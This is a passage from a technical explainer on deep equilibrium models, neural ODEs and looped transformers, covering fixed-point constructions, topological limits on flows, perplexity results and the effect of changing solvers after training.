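Every compartment starts at zero. The first application of F stores h1 in p and leaves useless values in q and r. The second computes h2 from p and stores it in q, and the third computes h3, the answer, from q and stores it in r. The depth is still three, and the state is as wide as the three original hidden states together. A fourth application would change nothing, so (h1, h2, h3) is a fixed point of F, and a DEQ can represent the network too.

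The theorem does not account for how large the tied layer's matrix becomes. Twelve layers of width 100 have 120,000 weights in their matrices. The tied state has 1,200 entries, so its matrix has 1.44 million entries, all but 110,000 of them zero. (The other 10,000 of the original weights multiply the input.) The DEQs that Bai and colleagues trained have dense matrices instead. The theorem does not show that a dense tied layer with as many weights as an ordinary network can compute the same functions, or that training would find the right weights. The construction also loses the memory saving, because its fixed point contains every hidden state of the original network, which ordinary backpropagation would store.

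This construction gives every layered network a fixed point, even one whose last layer changes the state more than all the others together, so it is not evidence that the hidden states of ordinary networks settle. Applying F more than three times has no further effect because the original network has only three layers, whatever its hidden states were doing.

When people tie the layers without widening them, the results depend on the measure. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison between a network with 24 separate layers and one with a 12-layer block that runs twice, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tied network predicted text worse but scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the network with separate layers.

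Bai and colleagues also asked whether stacking several DEQs would help, and proved that one is enough. Suppose that one DEQ finds z* = f(z*; x) and passes it to another, which finds u* = v(u*; z*). A single layer can update both states at once:

(z, u) → (f(z; x), v(u; z))

Two DEQs in sequence can be combined into one layer that updates both states, z and u, at each step. The combined layer's fixed point is (z*, u*), so it gives the same answer as the two DEQs in sequence. With f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, v(u; z) = 0.5u + z and x = 3, the separate DEQs settle at 6 and then at 12. The combined layer starts at (0, 0) and moves through (3, 0), (4.5, 3), (5.25, 6) and (5.625, 8.25) towards (6, 12).

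The single DEQ has the weights of both original DEQs and a state as wide as theirs combined, so the result gives no reason to expect a DEQ as wide as one of them to do as well as the pair. Combining them can also make the layer harder to analyse. In the example, f and v each halve distances when their input stays the same. But if two states differ by 1 in z and agree in u, the combined layer moves them about 1.12 apart, so it is not a contraction. The contraction theorem therefore no longer guarantees convergence, although the layer still converges because both eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 0.5.

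### The results on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103

Bai and colleagues tested the model on two collections of English text. Penn Treebank has about 888,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. WikiText-103, drawn from Wikipedia articles, is about 110 times larger and has a vocabulary of more than 260,000. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 24 means that the model's uncertainty about each word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 24 equally likely candidates.

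Most of the comparisons were with TrellisNet and Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also attend to stored states from the preceding stretch of text. In the table, "weights" excludes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words in the vocabulary.

| Text | Layered model | Weights, layered / DEQ | Perplexity, layered / DEQ | Training memory, layered / DEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | TrellisNet, 60 layers | 20M / 20M | 57.0 / 57.1 | 8.5 GB / 1.2 GB |
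| WikiText-103 | TrellisNet, 70 layers | 45M / 45M | 29.2 / 29.0 | 24.7 GB / 3.3 GB |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer-XL, 16 layers | 44M / 43M | 24.3 / 24.2 | 8.5 GB / 2.7 GB |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 72M / 70M | 23.6 / 23.2 | 9.0 GB / 3.7 GB |
| WikiText-103 | small tied Transformer-XL, 16 layers | 4.5M / 4.5M | 34.9 / 32.4 | 6.8 GB / 1.1 GB |

In each of the first four rows, the two models are nearly tied in accuracy. These comparisons are fairer than the MNIST experiment with the ODE-Net because the paired models have about the same number of weights. In the third row, the DEQ's single shared block has about as many weights as the Transformer-XL's sixteen separate layers combined.

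The last row is the best evidence that solving for the fixed point helps, since both models have tied weights and equally many of them. The DEQ did 2.5 points better than the network that applied its weights sixteen times. An untied four-layer network with 4.9 million weights did worse than either, at 35.8, so with this few weights, reusing them worked better than using each once.

The memory figures come from a benchmark with sequences of 150 words and batches of 15, which were not the settings used in training. They also overstate the DEQ's advantage when the layered model stores every state. Gradient checkpointing, which was already common, stores only some states and recomputes the others during the backward pass. It cut the 70-layer TrellisNet's memory use from 24.7 GB to 5.2 GB, so the DEQ's 3.3 GB is about a third less than the layered model needs with checkpointing.

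The DEQ-Transformer took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run. The DEQ-TrellisNet took 2.40 and 1.64 times as long as its 70-layer counterpart. The slowest sequence in a batch delays those that converge earlier, though Bai and colleagues found this loss fairly small. They shortened training by first training a two-layer tied stack and starting the DEQ from its weights.

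A much larger Transformer-XL, with 224 million weights outside the embeddings, had the best perplexity in the comparison, 18.7. Much of its memory demand came from wide hidden states, large batches and long sequences, which a DEQ would not have reduced.

### Language models since 2019

Large language models still consist of stacked layers. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 transformer layers and 1.6 trillion weights, and the later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers.

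Tied layers have come back in a more modest form, the looped transformer, which runs a block of layers a few times with the same weights. In November 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 twice, and the last 24 once. In a test with 30 billion weights, a looped version trained with about 10% more computation scored 30.42 on a mathematics competition benchmark, against 19.17 for an unlooped version of the same size. The number of passes is fixed at two, so the model does not solve for an equilibrium. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped.

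No large commercial language model is known to be a DEQ. In 2025, the largest language models built on the DEQ principle that Schöne and colleagues knew of were their own, with up to 1.3 billion weights. Each used a network of the ordinary Llama design as f and repeated it, first for four iterations and later for up to 32. After training on 207 billion tokens, the largest had a perplexity of 7.24, against 7.99 for an ordinary Llama with the same number of weights and the same training data. A repeated network with 760 million weights, also trained on this data, reached 7.90, slightly better than the ordinary one with 1.3 billion. The repeated networks used far more computation than the ordinary ones.

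That exchange of computation for weights probably explains much of why the approach has stayed small. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measures the exchange for looped models. One with 410 million weights that ran its block four times performed like an ordinary model with 580 million weights, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) reports further problems with DEQs, describing them as slow, sensitive to details of the architecture and potentially unstable. Research on DEQs for language continues on a small scale. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still uses WikiText-103, and its main aim is to get good predictions from only a few solver steps.

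### Whether a stack reaches the fixed point

Bai and colleagues found that their solver gradually needed more iterations as training went on, much as the neural ODE's solver needed more function evaluations. They suggested that training increases the largest factor by which the layer's Jacobian can stretch a vector. If so, training moves the layer away from being a contraction, and the loss does not discourage this. Later methods address the problem by guaranteeing or stabilising a fixed point.

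"Deep Equilibrium Models" also compares Broyden's method with repeatedly applying the same layer in a weight-tied transformer. After 12 passes through the training text, the repeated layers tended to oscillate around the fixed point, while Broyden's method converged to it steadily.

The layer f(z) = −0.95z + 3 shows how this can happen. Its fixed point is about 1.54. Repeated application converges because the layer is a contraction, but each step overshoots the fixed point and shrinks the error by only 5%. Starting from 0, a stack of 16 such layers outputs about 0.86 and a stack of 17 outputs about 2.18, while Broyden's method finds the fixed point in two steps. A finite stack of copies of a layer therefore may not compute the layer's fixed point.

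A network with tied weights does not need to converge to a fixed point. Training a 16-layer tied network adjusts its weights so that the sixteenth state gives good predictions. The loss does not include the fixed point, so replacing the sixteenth state with it could make the predictions worse.

Training strongly affects whether a looped model's state settles. Huang and colleagues trained looped language models with five repetitions and then ran them for 64. The extra repetitions raised perplexity by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five repetitions, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. In the second case, the state had nearly stopped changing in any way that mattered for prediction. Larger models show the same difference. The states of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, approach fixed points, while those of Ouro, another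 looped model, do not. Huginn's training varies the number of repetitions at random, so the state has to be useful wherever the loop stops, which favours a layer that leaves a good state unchanged, whereas Ouro's loop count is small and fixed.

All of these networks repeat a single layer or block, so it makes sense to ask whether they reach its fixed point. An ordinary language model applies each layer once, and a state that one layer would leave unchanged may change a lot in the next.

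## Nested spheres and steep functions: what each model can represent

A model can learn a function only if some setting of its weights computes it, and neural ODEs and DEQs differ in which functions they can compute. A neural ODE whose state has the same dimension as its input cannot separate a disc from a ring around it, however large the network that defines its vector field. A DEQ can, and it can also compute an arbitrarily steep function using a layer whose output changes only slowly with its input, if the solver runs for long enough.

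### Why paths cannot cross

The limit on neural ODEs comes from the uniqueness of solutions. Suppose that two paths start at different points and reach the same point at the same moment. Following the equation backwards from there would have to lead to both starting points, but Picard's theorem also holds in reverse time and allows only one past for each state. Paths that start apart therefore stay apart. (If the vector field changes with time, two paths may still pass through the same place at different times.)

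Paths on a line that never meet keep their order, so a one-dimensional flow cannot swap two points. Dupont, Doucet and Teh give the example of a function that sends −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The path from 1 starts 2 units above the path from −1 and would have to finish 2 units below it. The gap changes continuously, so at some moment it would be zero and the paths would meet. When Dupont and colleagues trained a one-dimensional flow on this function, it sent every input close to 0. An order-preserving map gets the lowest squared error on these two points by bringing both outputs as close to 0 as it can.

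A residual layer can compute the same function. With the correction f(h) = −2h, one layer maps h to −h, so 1 and −1 swap places without taking any of the values in between. The differential equation with the same f takes 1 to 0.135 and −1 to −0.135 in one unit of time. A one-dimensional ResNet can therefore swap the two points only by taking steps too large to approximate any flow.

The same obstacle exists in higher dimensions. Dupont and colleagues consider a function on the plane that equals −1 on a disc around the origin and 1 on a ring that surrounds the disc without touching it. Their neural ODE moves each input x to a new position φ(x), and a linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of φ(x). To get the outputs right, the ODE would have to move the disc and the ring to opposite sides of a straight line.

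A neural ODE in the plane cannot move a disc and the ring around it so that a straight line separates them, because its flow is continuous and reversible. The flow carries the area inside the ring's inner edge to a new area, whose boundary is the image of that edge. The new area is finite, so any straight line through a disc point's new position crosses the boundary on both sides of the point. The disc point therefore lies between two ring points. If all the ring points are on one side of a dividing line, the disc point must be on that side too.

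A shorter argument excludes many more functions. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the linear layer's weight vector multiplied by the Jacobian of the flow. That Jacobian is always invertible because the flow can run backwards, so the gradient is zero only if the weights are. A model with nonzero weights therefore has no critical points, which are points where the gradient is zero, such as the bottom of a bowl. But a smooth function that equals −1 on the disc and 1 on the ring must have a minimum in the region the ring encloses, and its gradient is zero there. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the general theorem that a neural ODE without extra dimensions, whose linear layers have full rank, cannot represent any function with a critical point, including x² on the line.

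### Squeezing between the sample points

These proofs concern whole regions, but training uses a finite sample, and a flow can pass between sampled points. Dupont and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a disc of radius 0.5 and 2,000 from a ring between radii 1 and 1.5. They tuned a ResNet and a neural ODE separately and trained each 20 times. In one dimension, where the disc becomes an interval and the ring becomes a pair of intervals on either side of it, the ResNet fitted the data easily and the neural ODE failed. In two dimensions, the neural ODE eventually fitted the data. Its flow pushed and stretched the disc against the ring, then broke through between ring points.

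A standard bound shows how steep the vector field must be to make such a break. If the field has Lipschitz constant L, following it for time T multiplies the distance between two states by at most exp(LT). The ring has an area of about 3.9, so its 2,000 points lie roughly 0.04 apart. Opening a gap one unit wide between two neighbours stretches their distance about 25-fold, which requires LT to be at least 3.2. This is feasible, but the field has to change quickly over a narrow strip, and an adaptive solver needs short steps to follow it.

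As the flow became harder to compute, the number of function evaluations nearly doubled during training on the one-dimensional data. Dupont and colleagues also removed slices of the plane from the training data, such as every point at an angle between 0 and 36 degrees, and measured the loss on the missing points. The neural ODE did much worse on these than on its training points, presumably because its flow had carried the disc out through the empty slice.

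### The extra dimension

Their remedy is to append zeros to the input and solve the ODE in the larger space. With one extra coordinate a, the input x becomes the point (x, 0) in a plane, and the field

dx/dt = −πa, da/dt = πx

rotates the plane by half a turn in one unit of time. The point (1, 0) travels over the top of a circle to (−1, 0), while (−1, 0) travels under the bottom to (1, 0). The two are always on opposite sides of the circle, and they swap places without meeting.

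For the disc and the ring, the field can move each point straight up from the plane at a speed equal to its squared distance from the origin. After one unit of time, the disc lies at heights up to 0.25 and the ring at heights from 1 to 2.25, so a horizontal plane at height 0.6 separates them.

The same trick lets an augmented neural ODE represent any reasonably smooth function G. If x stays fixed and the extra coordinate a starts at zero with da/dt = G(x), then a equals G(x) after one unit of time. But the differential equation adds nothing to the computation here, because the network that supplies the vector field has to compute all of G itself.

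Augmented models also rely on the final linear layer to represent functions such as x², which sends 1 and −1 to the same output. The flow can carry these inputs to two different points with the same first coordinate, and the linear layer then ignores the other coordinate. Without that layer, both paths would have to end at the same point, which a flow does not allow. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* proves that augmented models without linear layers around the ODE still cannot represent a large class of functions with critical points.

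Dupont and colleagues found the augmented model much easier to train. Its evaluation count hardly rose on the one-dimensional data, and its loss on the missing slices was near zero. They also tested both models on photographs, adding channels of zeros to each picture for the augmented model. A channel is one layer of the picture's numbers, such as the red values. The vector field was a small convolutional network, and the picture went straight into the ODE. The table gives results averaged over five runs for models of nearly equal size. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

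| Data | Weights, plain / augmented | Test accuracy, plain | Test accuracy, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84,395 / 84,816 | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 98.2% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 172,358 / 171,799 | 53.7% ± 0.2 | 60.6% ± 0.4 |
| SVHN | 172,358 / 171,799 | 81.0% ± 0.6 | 83.5% ± 0.5 |

The augmented models also took less computation to run. To reach a training loss of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the plain model needed about 100 function evaluations and the augmented one about 50. When Dupont and colleagues trained plain models to overfit MNIST, some needed more than 1,000 evaluations, and some flows became so extreme that the solver required steps smaller than the computer's arithmetic could represent.

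Equal weight counts rule out size as the explanation, but they do not show that crossing paths were the problem in these images. The plain MNIST model has to carry everything it computes in a single channel the size of the image. Extra channels also provide working memory, which would help even a network that follows no differential equation. The accuracies are also low compared with the roughly 94% that Lu and colleagues' 56-layer network reached on CIFAR-10 in 2017, so the experiment compares two ways of building an ODE model and gives little evidence about good classifiers. Dupont and colleagues report that the augmented models were still slower than ResNets, and that adding as many as 100 channels on MNIST made the results worse.

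Ordinary image networks already have the remedy. Dupont and colleagues point out that most ResNets begin with a convolution that turns a few channels into many. The downsampling layers in the 2018 ODE-Net of Chen and colleagues did the same, so the no-crossing limit does not undermine its MNIST result, although its vector field acts on images that ordinary layers have already processed.

The limit is harder to escape in normalizing flows, because they track a probability density in a space of fixed dimension, and adding coordinates changes the problem. Such a flow can only deform its initial noise distribution, which is connected, so if the data form two separate clusters, the flow's output joins them by a thin thread of low-probability points.

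Vanni and colleagues found the logging error in the 2018 paper while replicating the augmentation paper. They submitted their replication to the journal *ReScience C* in 2026.

### Narrow ResNets

An ordinary ResNet can jump where a flow has to slide, but only if its corrections are large enough. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, work out how large. They study networks whose hidden state is no wider than the input, with layers of the form

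h(k+1) = ε·h(k) + δ·f(h(k))

where ε scales the old state, δ scales the correction, and α = δ/ε is the ratio between them. In an ordinary ResNet both are 1.

The Jacobian of this layer is ε(I + αJ), where J is the Jacobian of f. It is singular only if αJv = −v for some nonzero vector v. This cannot happen if α is so small that αJ shortens every vector, or so large that αJ lengthens every vector. In both cases every layer's Jacobian is invertible, so the network has no critical points, whatever its depth. With small α the network behaves like a neural ODE, and with large α it behaves like a plain network without the residual connection. Only a network with α in between can have critical points.

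A single one-dimensional layer shows all three cases. Let f(h) = −2 tanh(h) and ε = 1, so the layer's slope is 1 − 2α/cosh²(h). With α = 0.4, the slope never falls below 0.2, so the function has no turning point. With α = 1, the slope is −1 at h = 0 and close to 1 far from 0, and the function turns at h = ±0.88. With α = 10, the turning points are at h = ±2.2, so the function has none between −2 and 2.

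For a ResNet with the 1/L factor, α is 1/L, so the network has exactly the neural ODE's limitation once it has more layers than the Lipschitz constant of its f. This result is sharper than convergence to an ODE because it holds at finite depth. It is consistent with an earlier theorem that ResNets as narrow as their input can approximate essentially any function, since that theorem allows weights of any size.

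Kuehn and colleagues also prove that no model without critical points can approximate a bowl-shaped function to arbitrary accuracy over a whole region. When the task is to separate a disc from a ring around it, the error appears as what they call a tunnel, a corridor through the ring, from the disc to the outside, that the model assigns to the disc's class. A trained plain network with two units per layer produces this tunnel, and it must misclassify some points however many layers it has. Neural ODEs produce the same tunnel.

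### Vector fields that change with time

The corridor can be very thin, though. Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026), in *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, study the usual design, with constant weights and time as an extra input:

dx/dt = Σ w_i · max(0, a_i·x + b_i·t + c_i)

Each unit i pushes the points on one side of a flat boundary in the direction w_i and has no effect on the others. The term b_i·t makes the boundary move at a constant speed.

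They prove that, in two or more dimensions, such a field with 2N units can carry any N distinct inputs exactly to any N distinct targets. The targets must be distinct because paths cannot merge. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixels, the construction needs 120,000 units with about 188 million weights, whereas the 2018 ODE-Net had 0.22 million in total.

Fitting the training points doesn't determine what happens between them, so Álvarez-López and colleagues also prove a result about regions. Given enough units, the field can carry many separate convex cells, each around its own training point, into small balls around their targets. If we cut the ring into many small cells with narrow gaps between them, the flow can move the cells aside and let the disc out. Inputs in the gaps still end up in the wrong place, which the topological proof shows is unavoidable, but the gaps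 can cover as small a share of the area as we like. As that share shrinks, the average error goes to zero, though the largest error stays large.

Training and testing measure average error, so the topological limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. But the guarantee on average error is also weak in high dimensions. For a target function with bounded slope and N random training examples in d dimensions, Álvarez-López and colleagues show that some setting of the weights has an average squared error of order N^(−2/(2+d)), the same rate as dividing the space into boxes and averaging the examples in each. This is 1/√N in two dimensions, but about N^(−0.0025) in 784 dimensions, where the bound barely improves as N grows.

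A field must depend on time to move whole cells as required. If it is constant in time, every path that reaches a given point leaves it in the same direction, whenever it arrives. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove that a time-independent field made of a two-layer network can still interpolate points that satisfy a geometric condition, but it cannot move whole cells as required.

### A gentle layer with a steep fixed point

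The no-crossing limit does not apply to DEQs because input injection gives each input its own layer. The states for all inputs can start at zero, and two of them can converge to the same point. For example, iterating f(z; x) = 0.5z − 0.5x converges to −x, which swaps 1 and −1, and iterating f(z; x) = 0.5z + 0.5x² converges to x². Viewed as a flow, the pair (x, z) moves through a larger space with x held fixed, so input injection is a form of augmentation.

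What DEQs gain beyond this is steepness. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, start from the function 1/x, which a layered network can follow towards zero only by growing. With a step size of 1, their example is the layer

f(z; x) = (1 − x)z + 1

Setting z = (1 − x)z + 1 gives xz = 1, so the fixed point is 1/x. For x between 0 and 1 the layer is a contraction, and each application multiplies the error by 1 − x. The fixed point grows without bound as x approaches 0, even though the layer contains no division and stays bounded there for any given z.

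| x | Fixed point | Slope of the fixed point | Iterations from z = 0 to within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −100 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −10,000 | 459 |

Implicit differentiation shows where the steepness comes from. The slope of the fixed point is ∂f/∂x multiplied by 1/(1 − J), where J is the layer's Jacobian. Here ∂f/∂x is −z and J is 1 − x, so the multiplier is 1/x. Since z = 1/x at the fixed point, the slope is −1/x². As x approaches 0, the layer approaches z + 1, which has no fixed point.

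Repetition gradually makes the function steeper. After k iterations starting from zero, the state is 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)^(k−1). At x = 0 the slope is −k(k − 1)/2, which is −21 after 7 iterations, −946 after 44 and about −105,000 after 459. The weights stay the same, while a layered network would need more or larger weights to become steeper.

By contrast, a flow run for a fixed time T stretches distances by at most exp(LT). A slope of 10,000 therefore requires LT to be at least 9.2, unless the final linear layer supplies some of the slope. The bound grows exponentially with LT, so it can be large, but for any fixed L and T, 1/x is steeper than the bound at inputs close enough to zero. If the same layer is read as an ODE, dz/dt = 1 − xz, and started from zero, its state at time T is (1 − exp(−xT))/x, which never exceeds T. With T = 100 and x = 0.001, the state reaches about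 95, while the fixed point is 1,000.

Liu and colleagues generalize the example. They call a layer regular if, for a fixed state, its output is Lipschitz in the input, with a constant that grows at most in proportion to the size of the state, and if, for a fixed input, it is a contraction in the state. The contraction factor may vary continuously with the input and come arbitrarily close to 1. They prove that the fixed points of regular layers, as functions of the input, are exactly the locally Lipschitz functions, those with a finite Lipschitz constant in some neighbourhood of every input. For example, 1/x and log x qualify on (0, 1], but a function that jumps at a point inside its domain does not.

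One has to be careful about what this proves, because a trivial layer also works. The layer 0.5z + 0.5F(x) has F(x) as its fixed point, but it must compute F directly, like the idle flow that adds G(x) to an extra coordinate. The useful version replaces 0.5 by a weight that depends on the input:

(1 − w(x))z + w(x)F(x)

The fixed point is still F(x). If w(x) is small wherever F is steep, the product w(x)F(x) can be gentle everywhere. For F = 1/x, choosing w(x) = x makes the product equal to 1 and gives back the layer above. Each iteration multiplies the error by 1 − w(x), which is close to 1 when w(x) is small, so the layer needs more iterations where F is steep.

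The number of steps depends on the solver, though. Because this layer is linear in z, Broyden's method finds 1/x in two steps for any x. Its estimate of the inverse slope supplies the division missing from the layer.

Some DEQ designs deliberately limit steepness. If a layer contracts by at least a factor c for every input and its slope in x is at most M, two fixed points can differ by at most M/(1 − c) times the distance between their inputs. With c = 0.9 and M = 1, the output's slope is at most 10. Liu and colleagues agree that this makes the model more robust to small changes in the input, but they argue that it gives up the advantage of a fixed point, and they recommend building knowledge of the problem into the layer instead. Their advice conflicts with making the equilibrium easy to find. Bai and colleagues noted that the layer generally has to be stable and constrained for the solver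 to find the equilibrium reliably, whereas a steep fixed point requires a layer that is close to having no fixed point.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on image reconstruction, scientific computing, operations research and reasoning by language models. Image reconstruction means recovering a picture from fewer noisy measurements than it has pixels. They proved that the best reconstruction is a locally Lipschitz function of the measurements if clean pictures lie on a smooth surface within the space of all pictures and the noise is small enough. They gave the layer the form of a classical reconstruction algorithm with learned parts, without forcing it to be regular. In the three tasks other than language, the trained layers were still Lipschitz in the input, and their iterates converged. As the number of iterations grew, the measured steepness of the output rose while its quality improved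 and then levelled off.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the test is weak. Any sequence of outputs that approaches a steep target must become steeper, so the rise confirms that the targets are steep and that the models fit them. It does not by itself show that a layered network with the same amount of computation would do worse. Whether extra iterations also improve puzzle-solving models is a separate question, because those models may not be approaching a fixed point.

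### Functions that a shallower network cannot match

In *Separation and Bias of Deep Equilibrium Models on Expressivity and Learning Dynamics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared DEQs with fully connected networks. They proved that approximating some DEQs of width m with a fully connected network requires almost exponential width if the network's depth grows more slowly than m. They also proved that DEQs of moderate size, with moderate weights, can approximate certain steep functions to within a small error everywhere. A fully connected network of bounded depth needs exponentially large weights to do this, even if its width is exponential.

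Folding illustrates how such a gap arises. Two ReLU units can fold an interval in half, so 100 layers of two units each can produce a sawtooth with 2^100 pieces. Bai and colleagues' construction, which packs a stack of layers into compartments of one tied layer, gives a DEQ with 200 units that has this sawtooth as its fixed point. A ReLU network can make roughly as many straight pieces as its width raised to the power of its depth, so matching the sawtooth takes a width of around 1,000 with 10 layers and around 10^15 with 2 layers.

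But the narrow 100-layer network also computes the sawtooth with 200 units. The DEQ's advantage here is the known advantage of deep networks over shallow ones. A DEQ has this advantage because its fixed point can hold the result of many successive operations. A separation of this kind favours the DEQ over networks shallower than its own width, but does not show that it beats a deep network of the same size.

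### What training finds

The theorems so far establish only whether suitable weights exist. If none exist, training cannot succeed. Training can also fail when they do exist, because it starts from random weights and follows the gradient, and it may stop far from the weights in the proof.

Kuehn and colleagues saw this in two-dimensional ResNets trained on the disc and the ring. With standard random starting weights, networks of width two and moderate depth typically learned the task without a tunnel. When they scaled the starting weights closer to zero, the tunnel appeared after training, even though the architecture could represent the same functions as before. Small starting weights make the network resemble a neural ODE, and in these experiments it still resembled one after training, though nobody has proved that it must. Whether a trained ResNet has the ODE's limits can therefore depend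 on the scale of its starting weights.

Trained weights can also outperform those constructed in a proof. In their proof, Álvarez-López and colleagues construct weights that reproduce crude box averages, which requires very wide networks. When they trained such models in the ordinary way on several regression tasks, the test errors were competitive with those of box averages and nearest-neighbour predictions, and often lower.

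The clearest result on what DEQs learn in training runs counter to the separation theorems. *Deep Equilibrium Models are Almost Equivalent to Not-so-deep Explicit Models* (Ling and colleagues, 2024) studies very wide DEQs with random initial weights. Training in small steps changes each weight very little, and the neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers fixed at the start, determines the result. The table has one entry for every pair of training examples, measuring how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Two wide networks with the same kernel and the same initial outputs learn the same function.

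Ling and colleagues compute this kernel for data from a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, when the number of dimensions and the number of examples are both large and comparable. The kernel depends on the DEQ's activation function and the variance of its weights only through a system of four equations. A designer can choose the activation functions of a shallow explicit network so that its kernel nearly matches, so on such data the DEQ's infinite depth gives it no advantage over a few ordinary layers.

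The two findings are compatible, since Wu and colleagues choose a function that suits the DEQ and allow it any weights, while Ling and colleagues fix the data and keep the weights close to random. Practical DEQs fit neither setting because they have finite width, their weights move far from their initial values, and their data are not chosen to favour them. The 2019 language experiments are closer to practical use, and most of the DEQs in them performed almost the same as layered networks of the same size.

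## Changing the solver after training

The theorems about neural ODEs concern the exact flow of a vector field, but a computer approximates that flow with a solver. If the solver takes long steps, its paths can cross, and a trained model may come to rely on these crossings, which are impossible in an exact flow. In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained neural ODE's solver with a more accurate one and checking whether the model's accuracy changes.

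### What a better solver should leave unchanged

A differential equation has one solution from each starting point, and every accurate solver comes close to it. If a trained model really is an ODE, a more accurate solver should give almost the same end states and predictions. If predictive accuracy falls, the vector field works only with the solver used in training, and the two together form a discrete network. With Euler's method, that network is a weight-tied ResNet.

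The test works only when the new solver is more accurate than the one used in training. A less accurate solver can spoil the predictions of a genuine ODE, so a loss of accuracy after switching to one is not evidence against the model.

The field f(h) = −2h shows how a model can fail when its solver changes. One Euler step swaps 1 and −1, which no flow on the line can do. Suppose that a final layer reads the class from the sign of the output. The table shows where different solvers take the point 1 by time 1 under this same field. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) combines four velocities in each step. Halving its step size cuts the error by a factor of about 16, compared with 2 for Euler's method.

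| Solver | Function evaluations | End state |
|---|---|---|
| One Euler step (as in training) | 1 | −1 |
| Two Euler steps | 2 | 0 |
| One midpoint step | 2 | 1 |
| One RK4 step | 4 | 0.333 |
| Exact flow | | 0.135 |

The model works perfectly with the solver it was built on. It fails with every other solver in the table, even though they all approximate the true flow more closely.

### Four tasks and a critical step size

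Ott and colleagues used networks in which the ODE does nearly all the computation. The input goes straight into one ODE that runs from time 0 to time 1, and a linear layer classifies the end state. The ODE's vector field does not change with time, so its exact paths cannot cross.

The earlier version of Ott and colleagues' paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), covers four tasks. Two are MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third uses three nested spheres, with the innermost and outermost forming one class. In the fourth, a particle slides with friction in a landscape with three valleys, and the model has to predict from the particle's starting position and velocity which valley it will come to rest in. They added this task because a differential equation generates the labels, so a neural ODE ought to suit it.

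Ott and colleagues trained models with Euler's method and with RK4 at many step sizes, using between 1 and 256 steps on the spheres. They then tested each model, without retraining, at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its training step size. They also tested the Euler-trained models with the midpoint method and RK4. The results are averages over five runs, which they chose from those that trained successfully.

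When the solver stayed the same after training, accuracy had no clear relation to step size, so ordinary test scores did not reveal which models had been trained with coarse steps. Under a more accurate solver, those models lost accuracy sharply, while models trained below a critical step size did not. Ott and colleagues set this threshold at the step size where the drop in accuracy reaches ten percentage points. RK4 tolerated longer steps than Euler's method, as one would expect from its smaller error.

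In the particle task, training with a step size of 1/256 produced smooth paths, while a step size of 1/8 produced paths that cross.

The critical step also depended on the task. With Euler's method, the threshold lay between 9 and 16 function evaluations on MNIST, 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10, 33 and 65 on the particle task, and 65 and 129 on the two-dimensional spheres. Ott and colleagues were surprised that the synthetic tasks needed more evaluations than the image tasks. (They write that the synthetic tasks had larger critical steps, but their evaluation counts imply smaller ones.) A likely reason is that the flow on the synthetic tasks has only two dimensions in which to move one class past another, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 models were also only about 55% accurate, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

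Models trained with an adaptive solver at a loose tolerance also lost accuracy under a tighter one on nearly every task. A solver's error estimate can be far too low when the vector field is not smooth. Because the field changes during training, a tolerance that is safe at the start may not be safe later.

### Why training fits the solver

A neural ODE's training loss depends on the solver's output, not on the exact flow, so training can produce a vector field whose errors cancel the solver's.

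Suppose that the data come from dz/dt = −z, observed every 0.5 units of time, and that the model is dz/dt = θz with one Euler step between observations. The true state shrinks by a factor of 0.607 per interval, and the Euler step multiplies it by 1 + 0.5θ. Training therefore gives θ = −0.787, which makes the predictions exact but the learned field about a fifth too weak. Switching to a more accurate solver after training makes the predictions worse, because it removes the solver error that the error in θ had offset. Two half-length Euler steps multiply the state by 0.645 per interval, and the exact solution of the learned equation multiplies it by 0.675. Training on the same data with RK4 would give θ = −1.0008, and training with Euler steps of 0.01 would give −0.995.

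*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) analyzes this effect in general by deriving the equation that training with a given solver approximates, called the "inverse modified differential equation". In experiments with known systems, the learned fields were closer to this equation than to the one that generated the data. The difference between the two equations shrank as the training solver became more accurate.

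A classifier is even less constrained, because it usually has no true field to recover. Ott and colleagues describe two ways it can come to depend on solver error.

Changing the solver after training can break a model by changing how paths cross. On the spheres, a model trained with two Euler steps of 1/2 sent points of different classes across each other's paths, because each step jumped over the region where the field turned. The final layer used where the points ended up to tell the classes apart. With steps of 1/4 at test time, the crossings changed and the layer could no longer separate the classes.

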